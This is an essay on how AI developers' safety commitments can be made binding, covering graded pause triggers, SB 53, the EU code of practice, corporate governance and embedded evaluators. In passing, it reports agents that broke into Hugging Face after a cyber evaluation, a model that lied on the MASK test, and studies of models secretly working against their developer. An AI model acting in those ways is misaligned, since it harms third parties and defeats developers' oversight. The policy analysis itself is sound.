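A graded response replaces one expensive step with several cheaper ones. In its policy, Anthropic says that it may make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding responses. For the pace of AI progress, a developer could set steps like these, with invented figures:

- **At 1.5 times the earlier pace:** publish the estimate every month.
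- **At 1.75 times:** wait 30 days before using a new model for AI research.
- **At 2 times:** start no new training run until central records cover all critical work.

With steps like these, the difference between 1.97 and 2 would still matter, but the developer would already have taken two steps at 1.97. It would also gain less by understating its estimate. But the developer would have to specify which estimate counts. METR's figure of 1.9 came with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, so the lower end would trigger only the first step, the central figure the first two, and the upper end all three.

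A developer can also give the decision to a named body that doesn't stand to lose from a pause. Anthropic mostly leaves it to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, currently co-founder Sam McCandlish, according to ETV Bharat. Even a well-chosen body can be too slow, so the promise should also specify what happens if it reaches no decision. Keeping the model on hold until the body rules is more cautious than letting the company go ahead after 30 days without an answer, which would treat delay as approval.

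Requiring a public explanation is an even lighter commitment. The developer may go ahead after reaching a trigger, but it must announce this and explain why. In the earlier example, this would raise the chance of detection from 50% to 100%, so the developer would have to weigh the full consequences of breaking a promise. A developer might still explain itself well and do something dangerous. The commitment also needs to specify where and by when the explanation must appear, such as on the policy page within 14 days. Otherwise, it may end up in an amended prospectus.

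Under version 2 of its policy, Anthropic would have had to argue for regulation, as well as give an explanation, whenever it used the escape clause. The current policy keeps a weaker form of this requirement. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by pointing to other developers while the industry's overall risk is high, it must describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

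A developer can address the disadvantage of pausing alone by making its promise to pause depend on what rivals do, but the wording can determine whether anyone pauses. Suppose two developers cannot see what the other is doing. If each has promised to pause *unless* the other carries on, both pause, but if each has promised to pause *only if* the other does, neither pauses. The two promises sound nearly the same, and a developer could describe itself as willing to stop under either one.

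The number of rivals that must meet the condition also matters. Anthropic's promise to match strong protections applies only if all competitors with highly capable models have them, so one careless company can release it from the promise. A developer could instead promise to match its two or three closest rivals. This would leave it exposed to competition from the careless one but make the promise much more likely to take effect. Either way, the developer would need to know which protections its rivals have, and for now it must rely largely on what they publish.

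## What does the law add to a voluntary framework?

For the largest developers, publishing a safety framework is no longer entirely voluntary. California has required one since 1 January 2026, and New York will from 1 January 2027. Illinois has passed a similar law, and the European Union requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks. Under each of these laws, the developer still writes most of its own framework. How much a law adds depends on who can change the framework, who would notice a breach, what the penalty for a breach is, and whether rivals have the same duties.

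### California's duty to follow your own framework

California's SB 53 applies in full to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires them to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework covering ten topics. These include capability thresholds, the safeguards that follow from them, the security of model weights, and the risks of using a model inside the company.

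The law lists topics that a developer's framework must cover but lets the developer choose its own standards. A developer must describe its thresholds, for example, but can set them wherever it likes. It must also describe how it uses outside assessors, but it could apparently comply by saying that it seldom uses any. It can weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, and nobody has to approve the justification.

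SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a company's models, how the company manages that risk, and whether it follows its framework. The ban on misleading statements about risk and its management isn't limited to the official framework, so it seems to cover voluntary documents such as Anthropic's Roadmap and Risk Reports. Anthropic wouldn't break the law by missing a Roadmap goal, but it could by falsely announcing that it had completed the goal.

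Neither ban applies to a statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances. When Anthropic assessed its risks in February 2026, it didn't know that its bioweapon filters were off for some contractors. If anyone challenged that assessment under SB 53, honesty alone wouldn't be a defence, because a court would also ask whether a careful company would have checked the filters.

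Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception. They also made confidential the summaries that companies send the state about the risks of internal use.

The state has few ways to find violations. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic check on compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. SB 53 does make whistleblowing easier. Companies may not punish employees who work on these risks for reporting a serious danger or a violation to the authorities. Large developers must also give these employees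 a way to report concerns anonymously within the company, and must update them monthly on the investigation.

Companies must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, but the definition is narrow. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model, the developer would have nothing to report until somebody was hurt. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it may well have fallen outside the duty too. Deception by a model can count without any injury, but only if the model deceives its own developer to get around its controls, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The legislative proposal that Anthropic (2026) published in June would count theft of the weights as an incident even if nobody is hurt.

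### When is a company in breach?

SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to break its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher collects three disputes that show how much the answer depends on the framework's wording.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and treated it as "High" in cybersecurity. Critics said the Preparedness Framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment, which OpenAI had not shown it had. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that those safeguards were meant only for models that could also act on their own for long periods. It also said it had no robust way to test for that ability. If a court agreed that the text was ambiguous, OpenAI would benefit from its own unclear drafting.

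A week before releasing Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google updated its "Deep Think" mode, which scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson first said that the older model's evaluations applied, and later that Google had done more. SB 53 requires a new report when a company substantially modifies a model, but the company itself explains in its framework what "substantially" means.

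xAI's case was the clearest because xAI had used a number. In August 2025, before SB 53 took effect, its framework ruled out deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit didn't apply to coding models. Anyone could compare the two figures. That is good for the public, but a lawyer advising the next company might conclude that it should leave the number out.

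SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, which is about eight minutes of sales at Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion. Suppose a company would gain $100 million by breaking a promise, and there is a 25% chance that the state proves it. The penalty would have to exceed $400 million to make keeping the promise cheaper, and that would take more than 400 separate violations. A public finding that the company broke the law would also hurt it, and for some companies that may matter more than the fine.

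### The European Union's code of practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries this risk. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later.

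A developer can show that it complies with the EU AI Act by following a code of practice published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show compliance another way. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

That chapter requires more of a safety framework than SB 53 does. A signatory must set risk acceptance criteria: it must define measurable levels of risk, explain why it considers the risk acceptable below a given level, and leave a safety margin. If the risk isn't acceptable, the signatory must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model. The signatory still chooses the levels and can define them by what a model can do, so the code doesn't require it to publish a probability of catastrophe.

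A signatory must also forecast when its models will pass the highest risk level they have reached so far, and may give a range of dates or a probability distribution. The example framework in METR (2025), which was first based on a draft of the code, includes a section for "Estimated timelines to higher tiers". Such forecasts could build a public track record if companies published them. But companies send the full framework to the Commission's AI Office and publish only a summary, and only where one is necessary to assess or reduce the risk, so officials may be able to score forecasts that the public can't.

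The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Anthropic earned at its third-quarter rate for a full year, 3% would be about $2 billion, or roughly 2,000 times California's maximum for one violation. In the example above, a 25% chance of a fine that size would be enough to deter the breach. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, though, and the Act allows smaller fines when a company cooperates.

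| Question | Voluntary policy | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the goal? | The developer | The developer, on ten required topics | The developer, following the code's criteria |
| Who can change it? | The developer | The developer, if it publishes a reason within 30 days | The developer, if it explains the change to the AI Office |
| Who sees a breach? | Mostly staff | Staff, and the state if someone reports it | The AI Office, which can demand documents and test models |
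| What does a breach cost? | Reputation | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| Are rivals bound? | No | Large developers covered by state law | Developers that offer such models in the EU |

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law, including in its duty to publish and follow a framework. Its fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The largest practical difference is New York's shorter deadline for reporting incidents, which is 72 hours. The blogger lockestep1776, in *Fifty Legislatures, One Machine*, argues that a company covered by both laws will work to the shorter deadline, so New York's deadline in effect applies to companies based in California. This is probably right for the first report, although California will still receive its own.

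Illinois's SB 315, which Amodei says Anthropic helped pass in early 2026, adds independent audits. These address the greatest weakness of California's law, because someone other than the company checks whether it followed its own framework. But an auditor can only compare a company's conduct with its framework, so, as Gallagher points out, a company that writes an undemanding one will probably pass.

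The undemanding bills are also the ones that have become law. California's governor vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares state bills up to June 2026 and finds that the most ambitious ones failed, while modest ones that mirrored what companies already did were enacted. Voluntary frameworks therefore had some of the influence on regulation that Anthropic hoped for, but they also gave legislators a low standard to copy.

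### Deception, securities and tort law

A developer's voluntary statements can have legal consequences even where no AI law applies. Three older branches of US law matter most, and each gives developers reason to be candid in some situations and vague in others.

#### Consumer protection

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices. Under its 1983 policy, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC has used this power to enforce privacy policies that no general federal law required companies to write. In 2012, Facebook settled charges that it had deceived its users about privacy, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that settlement.

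The FTC could treat a safety framework in the same way. If a company told customers it tested every model for a certain danger but had skipped the test, the claim would be false. But the claim might not matter to a customer who only wanted help with spreadsheets. A first offence also usually leads to an order to stop, with fines only if the company disobeys. A company can most easily avoid trouble by promising less, such as testing "where appropriate".

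#### Securities law

Investors who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the prospectus contains a material falsehood or omits something needed to keep it from being misleading. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them, so companies have a strong reason to be candid.

In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that an honest opinion in a prospectus isn't false just because it turns out to be wrong, but it can mislead if the company leaves out facts that undermine it. A company that writes "we believe the risk is low" would therefore be wise to mention a reviewer who thinks the evidence is weak.

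Other rules discourage detailed disclosure. In *Macquarie* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the main rule against securities fraud covers half-truths but not pure silence. So once a company's shares are trading, a detailed safety report gives investors more statements to challenge than no report would. Courts also tend to dismiss claims based on very general language, which makes "we take safety seriously" much safer in court than "we test every model every three months". In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), for example, a federal appeals court found that a health insurer's broad statements about its efforts to comply with regulations were too generic for investors to rely on.

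Securities law also protects investors, whose interests can differ from the public's. A danger that mainly affects people who don't own shares might barely change the share price.

#### Tort law

People harmed by an AI model could sue its developer for negligence (failing to take reasonable care). A published framework can help them because it shows which precautions the company thought necessary. If the company promised a filter and left it off, the promise is useful evidence. Courts don't usually treat a company's own rules as the legal standard of care, partly because this would punish companies for setting strict rules. A cautious lawyer may still prefer loose ones.

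Copying competitors is not a complete defence either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats lost their barges in a storm that a working radio would have warned them about. Few tug owners supplied radios, but the court still held the owner responsible, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. A court could likewise reject an AI developer's argument that its weak safeguards were no worse than its rivals'.

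US evidence law already has a rule meant to keep liability from discouraging safety. If a company fixes a fault after an accident, victims generally can't use the repair to prove that the company was negligent. Legislators could protect honest risk estimates in a similar way, for example by barring plaintiffs from using a published estimate as proof of fault if the company had acted on it. It would be difficult to do this without also protecting a company that published an alarming estimate and carried on regardless.

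Tort law is weakest for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1 in 1,000 risk of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company can lose at most $1 trillion, so its expected loss is only $1 billion. Spending $2 billion to remove the risk would therefore cost the company more than it expects to save. A lawsuit also comes after the harm, and after some catastrophes there might be no functioning court to hear it.

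Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft bill of March 2026 would expand liability by letting people sue AI developers for negligence and, in some cases, without proving fault (Stone, 2026, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability*). From 9 December 2026, new EU rules will treat software, including AI, as a product, so people injured by a defective AI system will be able to claim compensation without proving negligence.

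### Anthropic's two frameworks

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, arguing that the law would formalise practices that Anthropic and others already followed, such as its Responsible Scaling Policy, and back them with penalties. But when the law was about to take effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other regulations instead of submitting the older policy, which it said would remain voluntary.

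| | Frontier Compliance Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Anthropic's framework under SB 53 | Voluntary |
| Dangers covered | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage and loss of control | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research |
| What follows from a high level of ability | Tiers of ability and a general approach to safeguards | Listed plans, Risk Reports, dated goals and limited promises to delay |
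| Cost of not following it | Up to $1 million per violation | Reputation, plus a possible penalty for misleading statements about it |

The legal document is broader than the voluntary framework in one respect, since it has tiers for cyberattacks. This matters because cyberattacks are the danger that AI models have come closest to causing.

Critics find the legal document much weaker in other respects. Gallagher calls it significantly thinner than the policy and says it attaches no binding safeguards to its tiers. In a list quoted by Zvi, Nathan Calvin complains that it contains no binding provisions on how Anthropic uses its models internally. SB 53 requires a framework to cover internal use, but a company can comply by describing its approach without promising a particular safeguard. In his essay on pacing the frontier, Zvi concludes that Anthropic will write one document for the law and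 another "for real". Amodei defends the separate framework as necessary for flexibility.

The critics claim more broadly that legal duties make companies promise less, and the timing supports part of that claim. When Anthropic published the compliance framework in December 2025, its voluntary policy still contained the promise to pause if it couldn't meet its safety requirements. Anthropic left that promise out of the framework, where breaking it could have brought a penalty, and kept it in the voluntary policy, which carried none. In May 2026, OpenAI also wrote a separate governance document to meet its legal duties.

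The law is much harder to blame for the changes to the voluntary policy. Anthropic weakened that policy in October 2024, March 2025 and May 2025, before California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. When it dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, it cited competition and the difficulty of the required safeguards. SB 53 attached no penalty to breaking that promise, because it wasn't in the legal framework. Amodei also says Anthropic argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed. This is his own account, but it doesn't fit a company that mainly wanted light duties.

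The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim, that companies put less into a document they can be fined over than into one they can't. Whether this leaves the public worse off depends on what the company would have done without the law. The law requires companies that had promised nothing to promise something, but for Anthropic, which had already promised a good deal, it mostly added a second document with less in it.

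Anthropic wrote in December that the law would ensure that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". Two months later, it openly abandoned its most important one, with a long explanation. That is roughly all SB 53 would have required if the commitment had been in the legal framework, so keeping it in a separate document made little difference to Anthropic's freedom to change it.

The law matters more for goals that Anthropic keeps and then misses. By 1 October 2026, the company had tested its arguments about alignment less than it had intended. If that goal had been part of its SB 53 framework, the Attorney General could have called the shortfall a violation. A lawyer would have foreseen that risk and probably advised Anthropic not to set the goal, or to word it so loosely that the company couldn't fail to meet it. Raising the fine would strengthen this incentive to omit or weaken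 goals, unless the law also set minimum contents for a framework so that a company couldn't reduce its legal risk by leaving things out.

### Amodei's case for a stricter law

In his November 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". His main reason, as Mathur reports it, is that even if most developers follow good safety standards, one that doesn't could put the public at risk. He wants companies to assess a new frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would check the model, and regulators could block its training or release if the danger was unacceptable.

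This addresses the largest weakness of a voluntary promise to pause, because a rival would no longer gain by continuing. It would also fill a gap in SB 53, which gives California no power to stop a model. By June 2026 Amodei thought transparency laws were no longer enough, and compared AI models to aircraft, which must pass tests before they carry passengers.

Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they comply with every AI regulation. This would keep some pressure on a company whose legal framework was thin. He doesn't think liability is enough by itself, which fits the example of the company that can't pay for the harm it causes.

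Anthropic's lobbying hasn't always matched this position. In the November essay, Amodei opposes broad "preemption", in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. But Anthropic had shared a draft bill with Congress, later leaked, that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Calvin thought the bill would also have made it enormously hard for the government to block a model. Amodei agreed the company could have handled the bill better.

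### Federal proposals

Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by 2 December 2026, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). Several drafts are in circulation. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) describes a 269-page House draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports on negotiations in the Senate.

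| Proposal | Main duties | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Blackburn draft, March 2026 | A duty of care, and wider liability for developers | Overrides some, but lets states protect people more strongly |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | Binding duties for frontier developers with revenue of at least $500 million | Overrides laws on the development of models for three years |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | A duty of care, and a federal power to block unsafe models | Overrides state AI laws |

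If a federal law preempted SB 53 and replaced it with something weaker, developers would have fewer obligations than they have now and might no longer have a legal duty to follow their own frameworks. Utah legislator Doug Fiefia objected to a three-year override in another proposal, the Frontier AI Act, because "Three years is a lifetime in AI". Matt Schruers, the head of a technology trade group, replied that companies need one consistent national standard and that conflicting rules are hardest on small firms. The concern about small firms applies less to frontier safety laws, since California's main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

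Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group also criticized the House draft for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) writes for the libertarian Cato Institute that many members of the new Congress want heavy regulation, but that a bill must survive a veto from an administration that prefers a light touch. He sees this as a chance for a modest law that deals with the main concerns without holding back innovation.

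### What regulation can't yet do

The best argument against detailed rules is that nobody knows what to write in them. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) makes this criticism of OpenAI's proposed federal plan. Many of the plan's obligations depend on tests and institutions that don't exist yet. For instance, there is no agreed way to measure how far AI is improving itself. Lawmakers who wanted to limit self-improvement today would have to choose between measures that can give very different results, such as the 12-fold gain in productivity that Anthropic's staff reported and the twofold gain in the pace of progress.

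The policy analyst Dean Ball argues that SB 53 is better for not prescribing methods, because the technology changes too fast for officials to pick the right ones. Colorado's experience gives this some support. The state passed a broad AI law in May 2024, delayed it twice, and replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect. The new version dropped the duty of care and the risk assessments. A lawsuit by xAI and pressure from the federal government also contributed, so the outcome reflects politics as much as the law's drafting.

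Ball's argument counts against technical rules written by legislators, but not against audits, larger fines or a ban on misleading statements, since none of these requires officials to know how to test a model. It also doesn't imply that companies should write the standards themselves. Gallagher points to accounting, where an expert non-profit body writes the rules for company accounts and a federal regulator oversees that body. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed something similar for AI. The government would decide which outcomes it wants, and licensed private bodies would compete to develop ways of achieving them. Developers might choose the most lenient body, so the government would have to be willing to withdraw licences.

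Laws also become outdated faster than company policies. California's Department of Technology will recommend updates to SB 53's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but they take effect only if the legislature acts. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations will probably need updating first. Anthropic warns in its June proposal that training dangerous models may take less computing power over time, in which case some would fall below the threshold.

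Developers abroad are harder to regulate. A US law could bind Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the EU can fine a foreign company that sells to Europeans. But neither the US nor the EU can do much about a foreign developer that has no local business and lets anyone download its weights. Mathur reports Amodei's estimate that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones. If that is right, a strict US law could delay the first model with a dangerous ability and give defenders time to prepare, but within about a year they might face a model that no American or European regulator had approved.

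## Can company structure, outside evaluators or agreements between developers make a commitment hold?

Developers can make their promises harder to break without waiting for legislation. They can give power over the company to someone outside management, let independent researchers check its work, or agree with rivals to act together. How well each works depends on who can cancel it and what a developer loses by ignoring it.

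### What directors of a public benefit corporation have to weigh

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, a legal form for companies that pledge to balance profit with a public purpose. In an AP report carried by Boston 25 News, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter to explain how this form differs from an ordinary corporation. Musk offered so much more than the directors' advisers thought Twitter was worth that refusing would have breached the directors' duties to stockholders, even if they had thought he was the wrong person to run the site. Directors of a public benefit corporation could also have considered the effect on the public.

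Delaware law requires directors of a public benefit corporation to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the company's stated public benefit. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* quotes this requirement from Anthropic's prospectus. The law doesn't rank the three, so a board may hold back a profitable model because it is dangerous, or release it because the revenue will pay for safety research. This legal form therefore protects directors who keep an expensive safety promise but doesn't require them to keep it.

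Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balance, so members of the public can't, even if they are the ones in danger. In a listed company, stockholders need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* gives Anthropic's expected valuation as $1.5 trillion, so an investor with about 0.0001% of the company could bring a case. But courts will accept almost any decision that informed directors without a conflict of interest could reasonably have made, so stockholders who sue are unlikely to win. Many stockholders would also profit from a faster release.

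Delaware requires a public benefit corporation to report to stockholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but the board chooses the measures. A company can also give up this legal form if its board and a majority of the voting power agree, unless its charter requires more. The form has little track record under pressure. The publicly traded examples the AP names, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller than Anthropic or OpenAI.

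### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic added the Long-Term Benefit Trust because the company's legal form alone gives outsiders little power. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic says it wanted its directors to have the right incentives for decisions with consequences far beyond the company.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has places for five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who helped draft the design as Anthropic's outside lawyers, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Anthropic chose the first trustees, and since then the trustees have chosen their own successors after consulting the company. Trustees serve one-year terms and can request any information reasonably appropriate to their purpose, although Anthropic may refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' secrets.

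The trust's main power is to elect directors, and it is weaker than it first appears. Anthropic tells investors that the trust elects a majority of the board. According to the AP, the trust elects three of the seven directors directly, and other stockholders elect another three. The founders dominate the stockholder vote because a company they own together, Founder LLC, holds 50.1% of the voting power. The trust nominates the seventh director, but it needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove that person, and the AP expects the founders to control that committee.

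The trust's own power helped create that obstacle. Because the trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq's rules treat Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempt it from needing an independent nominating committee. The Standard reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, on the committee.

Suppose Anthropic misses its January deadline for central records of AI development, and the trustees think it should stop training new models until the records exist. They could ask for internal reports, advise the board, and replace the three directors they control with people who agree with them. If the board decides by simple majority, those three would still be one vote short of ordering a pause or dismissing the chief executive, and the trustees can't do either themselves. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos,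 Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that the trust could not remove any employee.

The Responsible Scaling Policy also gives the trust a say over some Risk Reports. But the board can change that policy, so this power is easier to take away than the trust's right to elect directors.

Stockholders can change the trust without its consent if a large enough majority agrees. Morley and colleagues call this a failsafe that protects stockholders. According to AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, the company's 2024 charter required that, from November 2025, a change have either 85% of the general voting power or set majorities among the founders and two groups of investors. A change also needed the votes of 75% of the board. On a board of seven that means six votes, so three directors loyal to the trust could have blocked it.

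That charter predates the share classes Anthropic created for its public offering. Zvi concludes from the prospectus that the founders can now overrule the trust if employees side with them. Employees have a special class of shares for such votes, and their voting power depends almost entirely on how much stock they have pledged to charity. So the trust could stop outside investors from weakening its powers, but perhaps not the founders and employees together.

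The company and some long-standing stockholders can take the trustees to court to enforce the trust's terms, according to Morley and colleagues. AI Lab Watch thought this might let them subvert the trust. In the LessWrong version of *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, the same critic later reported that an independent person had said this is normal in Delaware and matters only if trustees break the rules. The critic hadn't verified this, and the trust agreement wasn't public.

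The choice of trustees matters as much as their powers. In January 2026 the trust appointed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who had co-led the state's working group on frontier AI (Anthropic, 2026). Two founding trustees left at the same time. Zvi thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If he is right, the trustees may be quicker to notice a conflict of interest than a weak argument that a model is safe.

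### The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee

OpenAI's structure gives people outside the business more direct power over safety. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it made 20 concessions to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The most important, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that opposed the restructuring, is that when the directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only the company's mission of making sure advanced AI benefits humanity. They can't consider stockholders' financial interests, which Anthropic's directors must weigh.

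The Foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee, which can require OpenAI to reduce a risk and can halt the release of a model. If the company missed a safety goal, the committee could hold back the next model until the work was done. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in a lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman that it had formally requested a delay twice and that its questions had delayed other models. He said the company had not resisted.

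But the committee may hear about problems too late. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. In June 2026, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by its agents to a cyber evaluation but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". The agents broke into Hugging Face the following month. Outsiders don't know whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warning signs. OpenAI also hasn't published its definition of a "safety and security" decision, so outsiders can't tell exactly what needs the committee's approval.

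The committee isn't very independent either. Kolter was the only member of the Foundation's board who didn't also sit on the company's board. OpenAI had promised to add a second such director within a year of the restructuring, but hadn't done so by September. Instead it had appointed two people to both boards, and each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer.

OpenAI made its concessions to two states, so it can't rewrite them as freely as its Preparedness Framework. An attorney general is also a more credible enforcer than a stockholder who profits from quick releases. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026. He described the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a "loss of control".

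On paper, OpenAI's committee is better able than Anthropic's trust to act on a missed safety goal, because it can stop a model directly. Anthropic's trustees are more clearly separate from the board they oversee. But no published rule requires either body to act when its company misses a safety goal.

### When a board used its power

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive in November 2023, saying it had lost confidence in him. The directors had the legal power to do so and no duty to increase profits. He returned five days later, and two of the three directors who had dismissed him resigned. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* attributes the reversal to pressure from Microsoft, other investors and staff who held valuable shares.

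The case shows that a legal power is little use if exercising it leaves the company unable to function, although the dispute wasn't about a missed safety goal. Investors can withhold money and employees can threaten to leave. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that a similar crisis could happen there.

A less drastic power is easier to use. Delaying one model for a month disrupts a company far less than dismissing its chief executive, so employees are less likely to revolt. This gives OpenAI's committee an advantage over a trust whose main power is to replace directors. Clear goals would help both bodies justify their decisions. OpenAI's board gave a vague reason for dismissing its chief executive in 2023, and a decision based on a published test that the company had failed would have been easier to defend.

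### From "employee-like access" to four pilot projects

Trustees and committee members depend on managers to tell them what is happening. Embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work within a developer, could find out for themselves. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving such evaluators access like an employee's, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November:

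| Assessor | What it will examine | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training through rewards) | METR sets its own priorities within that run; the scope of a second project on monitoring was still open |
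| Transluce | The quality and coverage of alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training | Six weeks; no publication of results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will publish some of them |

Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that Apollo can study code, training data and intermediate versions of models under its agreement with OpenAI, but only for the agreed models, periods and questions. OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable.

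The rules on publication are similar. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't request a removal just because it dislikes a finding. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. If an OpenAI employee tells Apollo something in conversation, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

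METR's October review of Anthropic's Risk Report took place under terms that let Anthropic veto publication altogether. Apollo's terms are better because they at least let it tell readers that something is missing. But the statement "we could not assess this question" may attract much less attention than the missing evidence would have.

### Does OpenAI's programme meet the pledge?

Critics say these agreements fall well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out in WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo may speak freely only with staff whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else contacts Apollo's researchers, they must bring in OpenAI before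 discussing anything substantive.

Access to Slack and casual conversation matters because an outside assessor doesn't know what to ask about. Suppose 20 of a company's 2,000 employees know that a safeguard has failed, and the company approves 50 employees for interviews. Even if the company picked them at random, the chance that at least one of them knew would be only about 40%. An assessor with access to the company's messages could search for the problem, and one who could talk to anybody could follow a rumour from person to person.

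Some of the critics have worked at OpenAI. Zvi quotes three safety researchers whom the company had recently fired, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration. One, Mikita Balesni, recalls watching auditors negotiate for small improvements in access during the week he left, and asking colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public promise. The three have a grievance, but the published terms support their main point.

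OpenAI replies that nobody has yet set standards for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees. OpenAI also says they get some of the same internal resources as its own researchers, including unreleased models, source code and monitoring systems. This goes beyond testing a product shortly before release.

The critics are nevertheless right that the agreements fall short of the pledge, because an assessor with a few months, a fixed list of questions and a list of approved colleagues doesn't have the access an employee has. The agreements could still produce valuable evidence, and OpenAI could treat them as a first step. That would be more convincing if the company published a date by which assessors would have the access Altman described.

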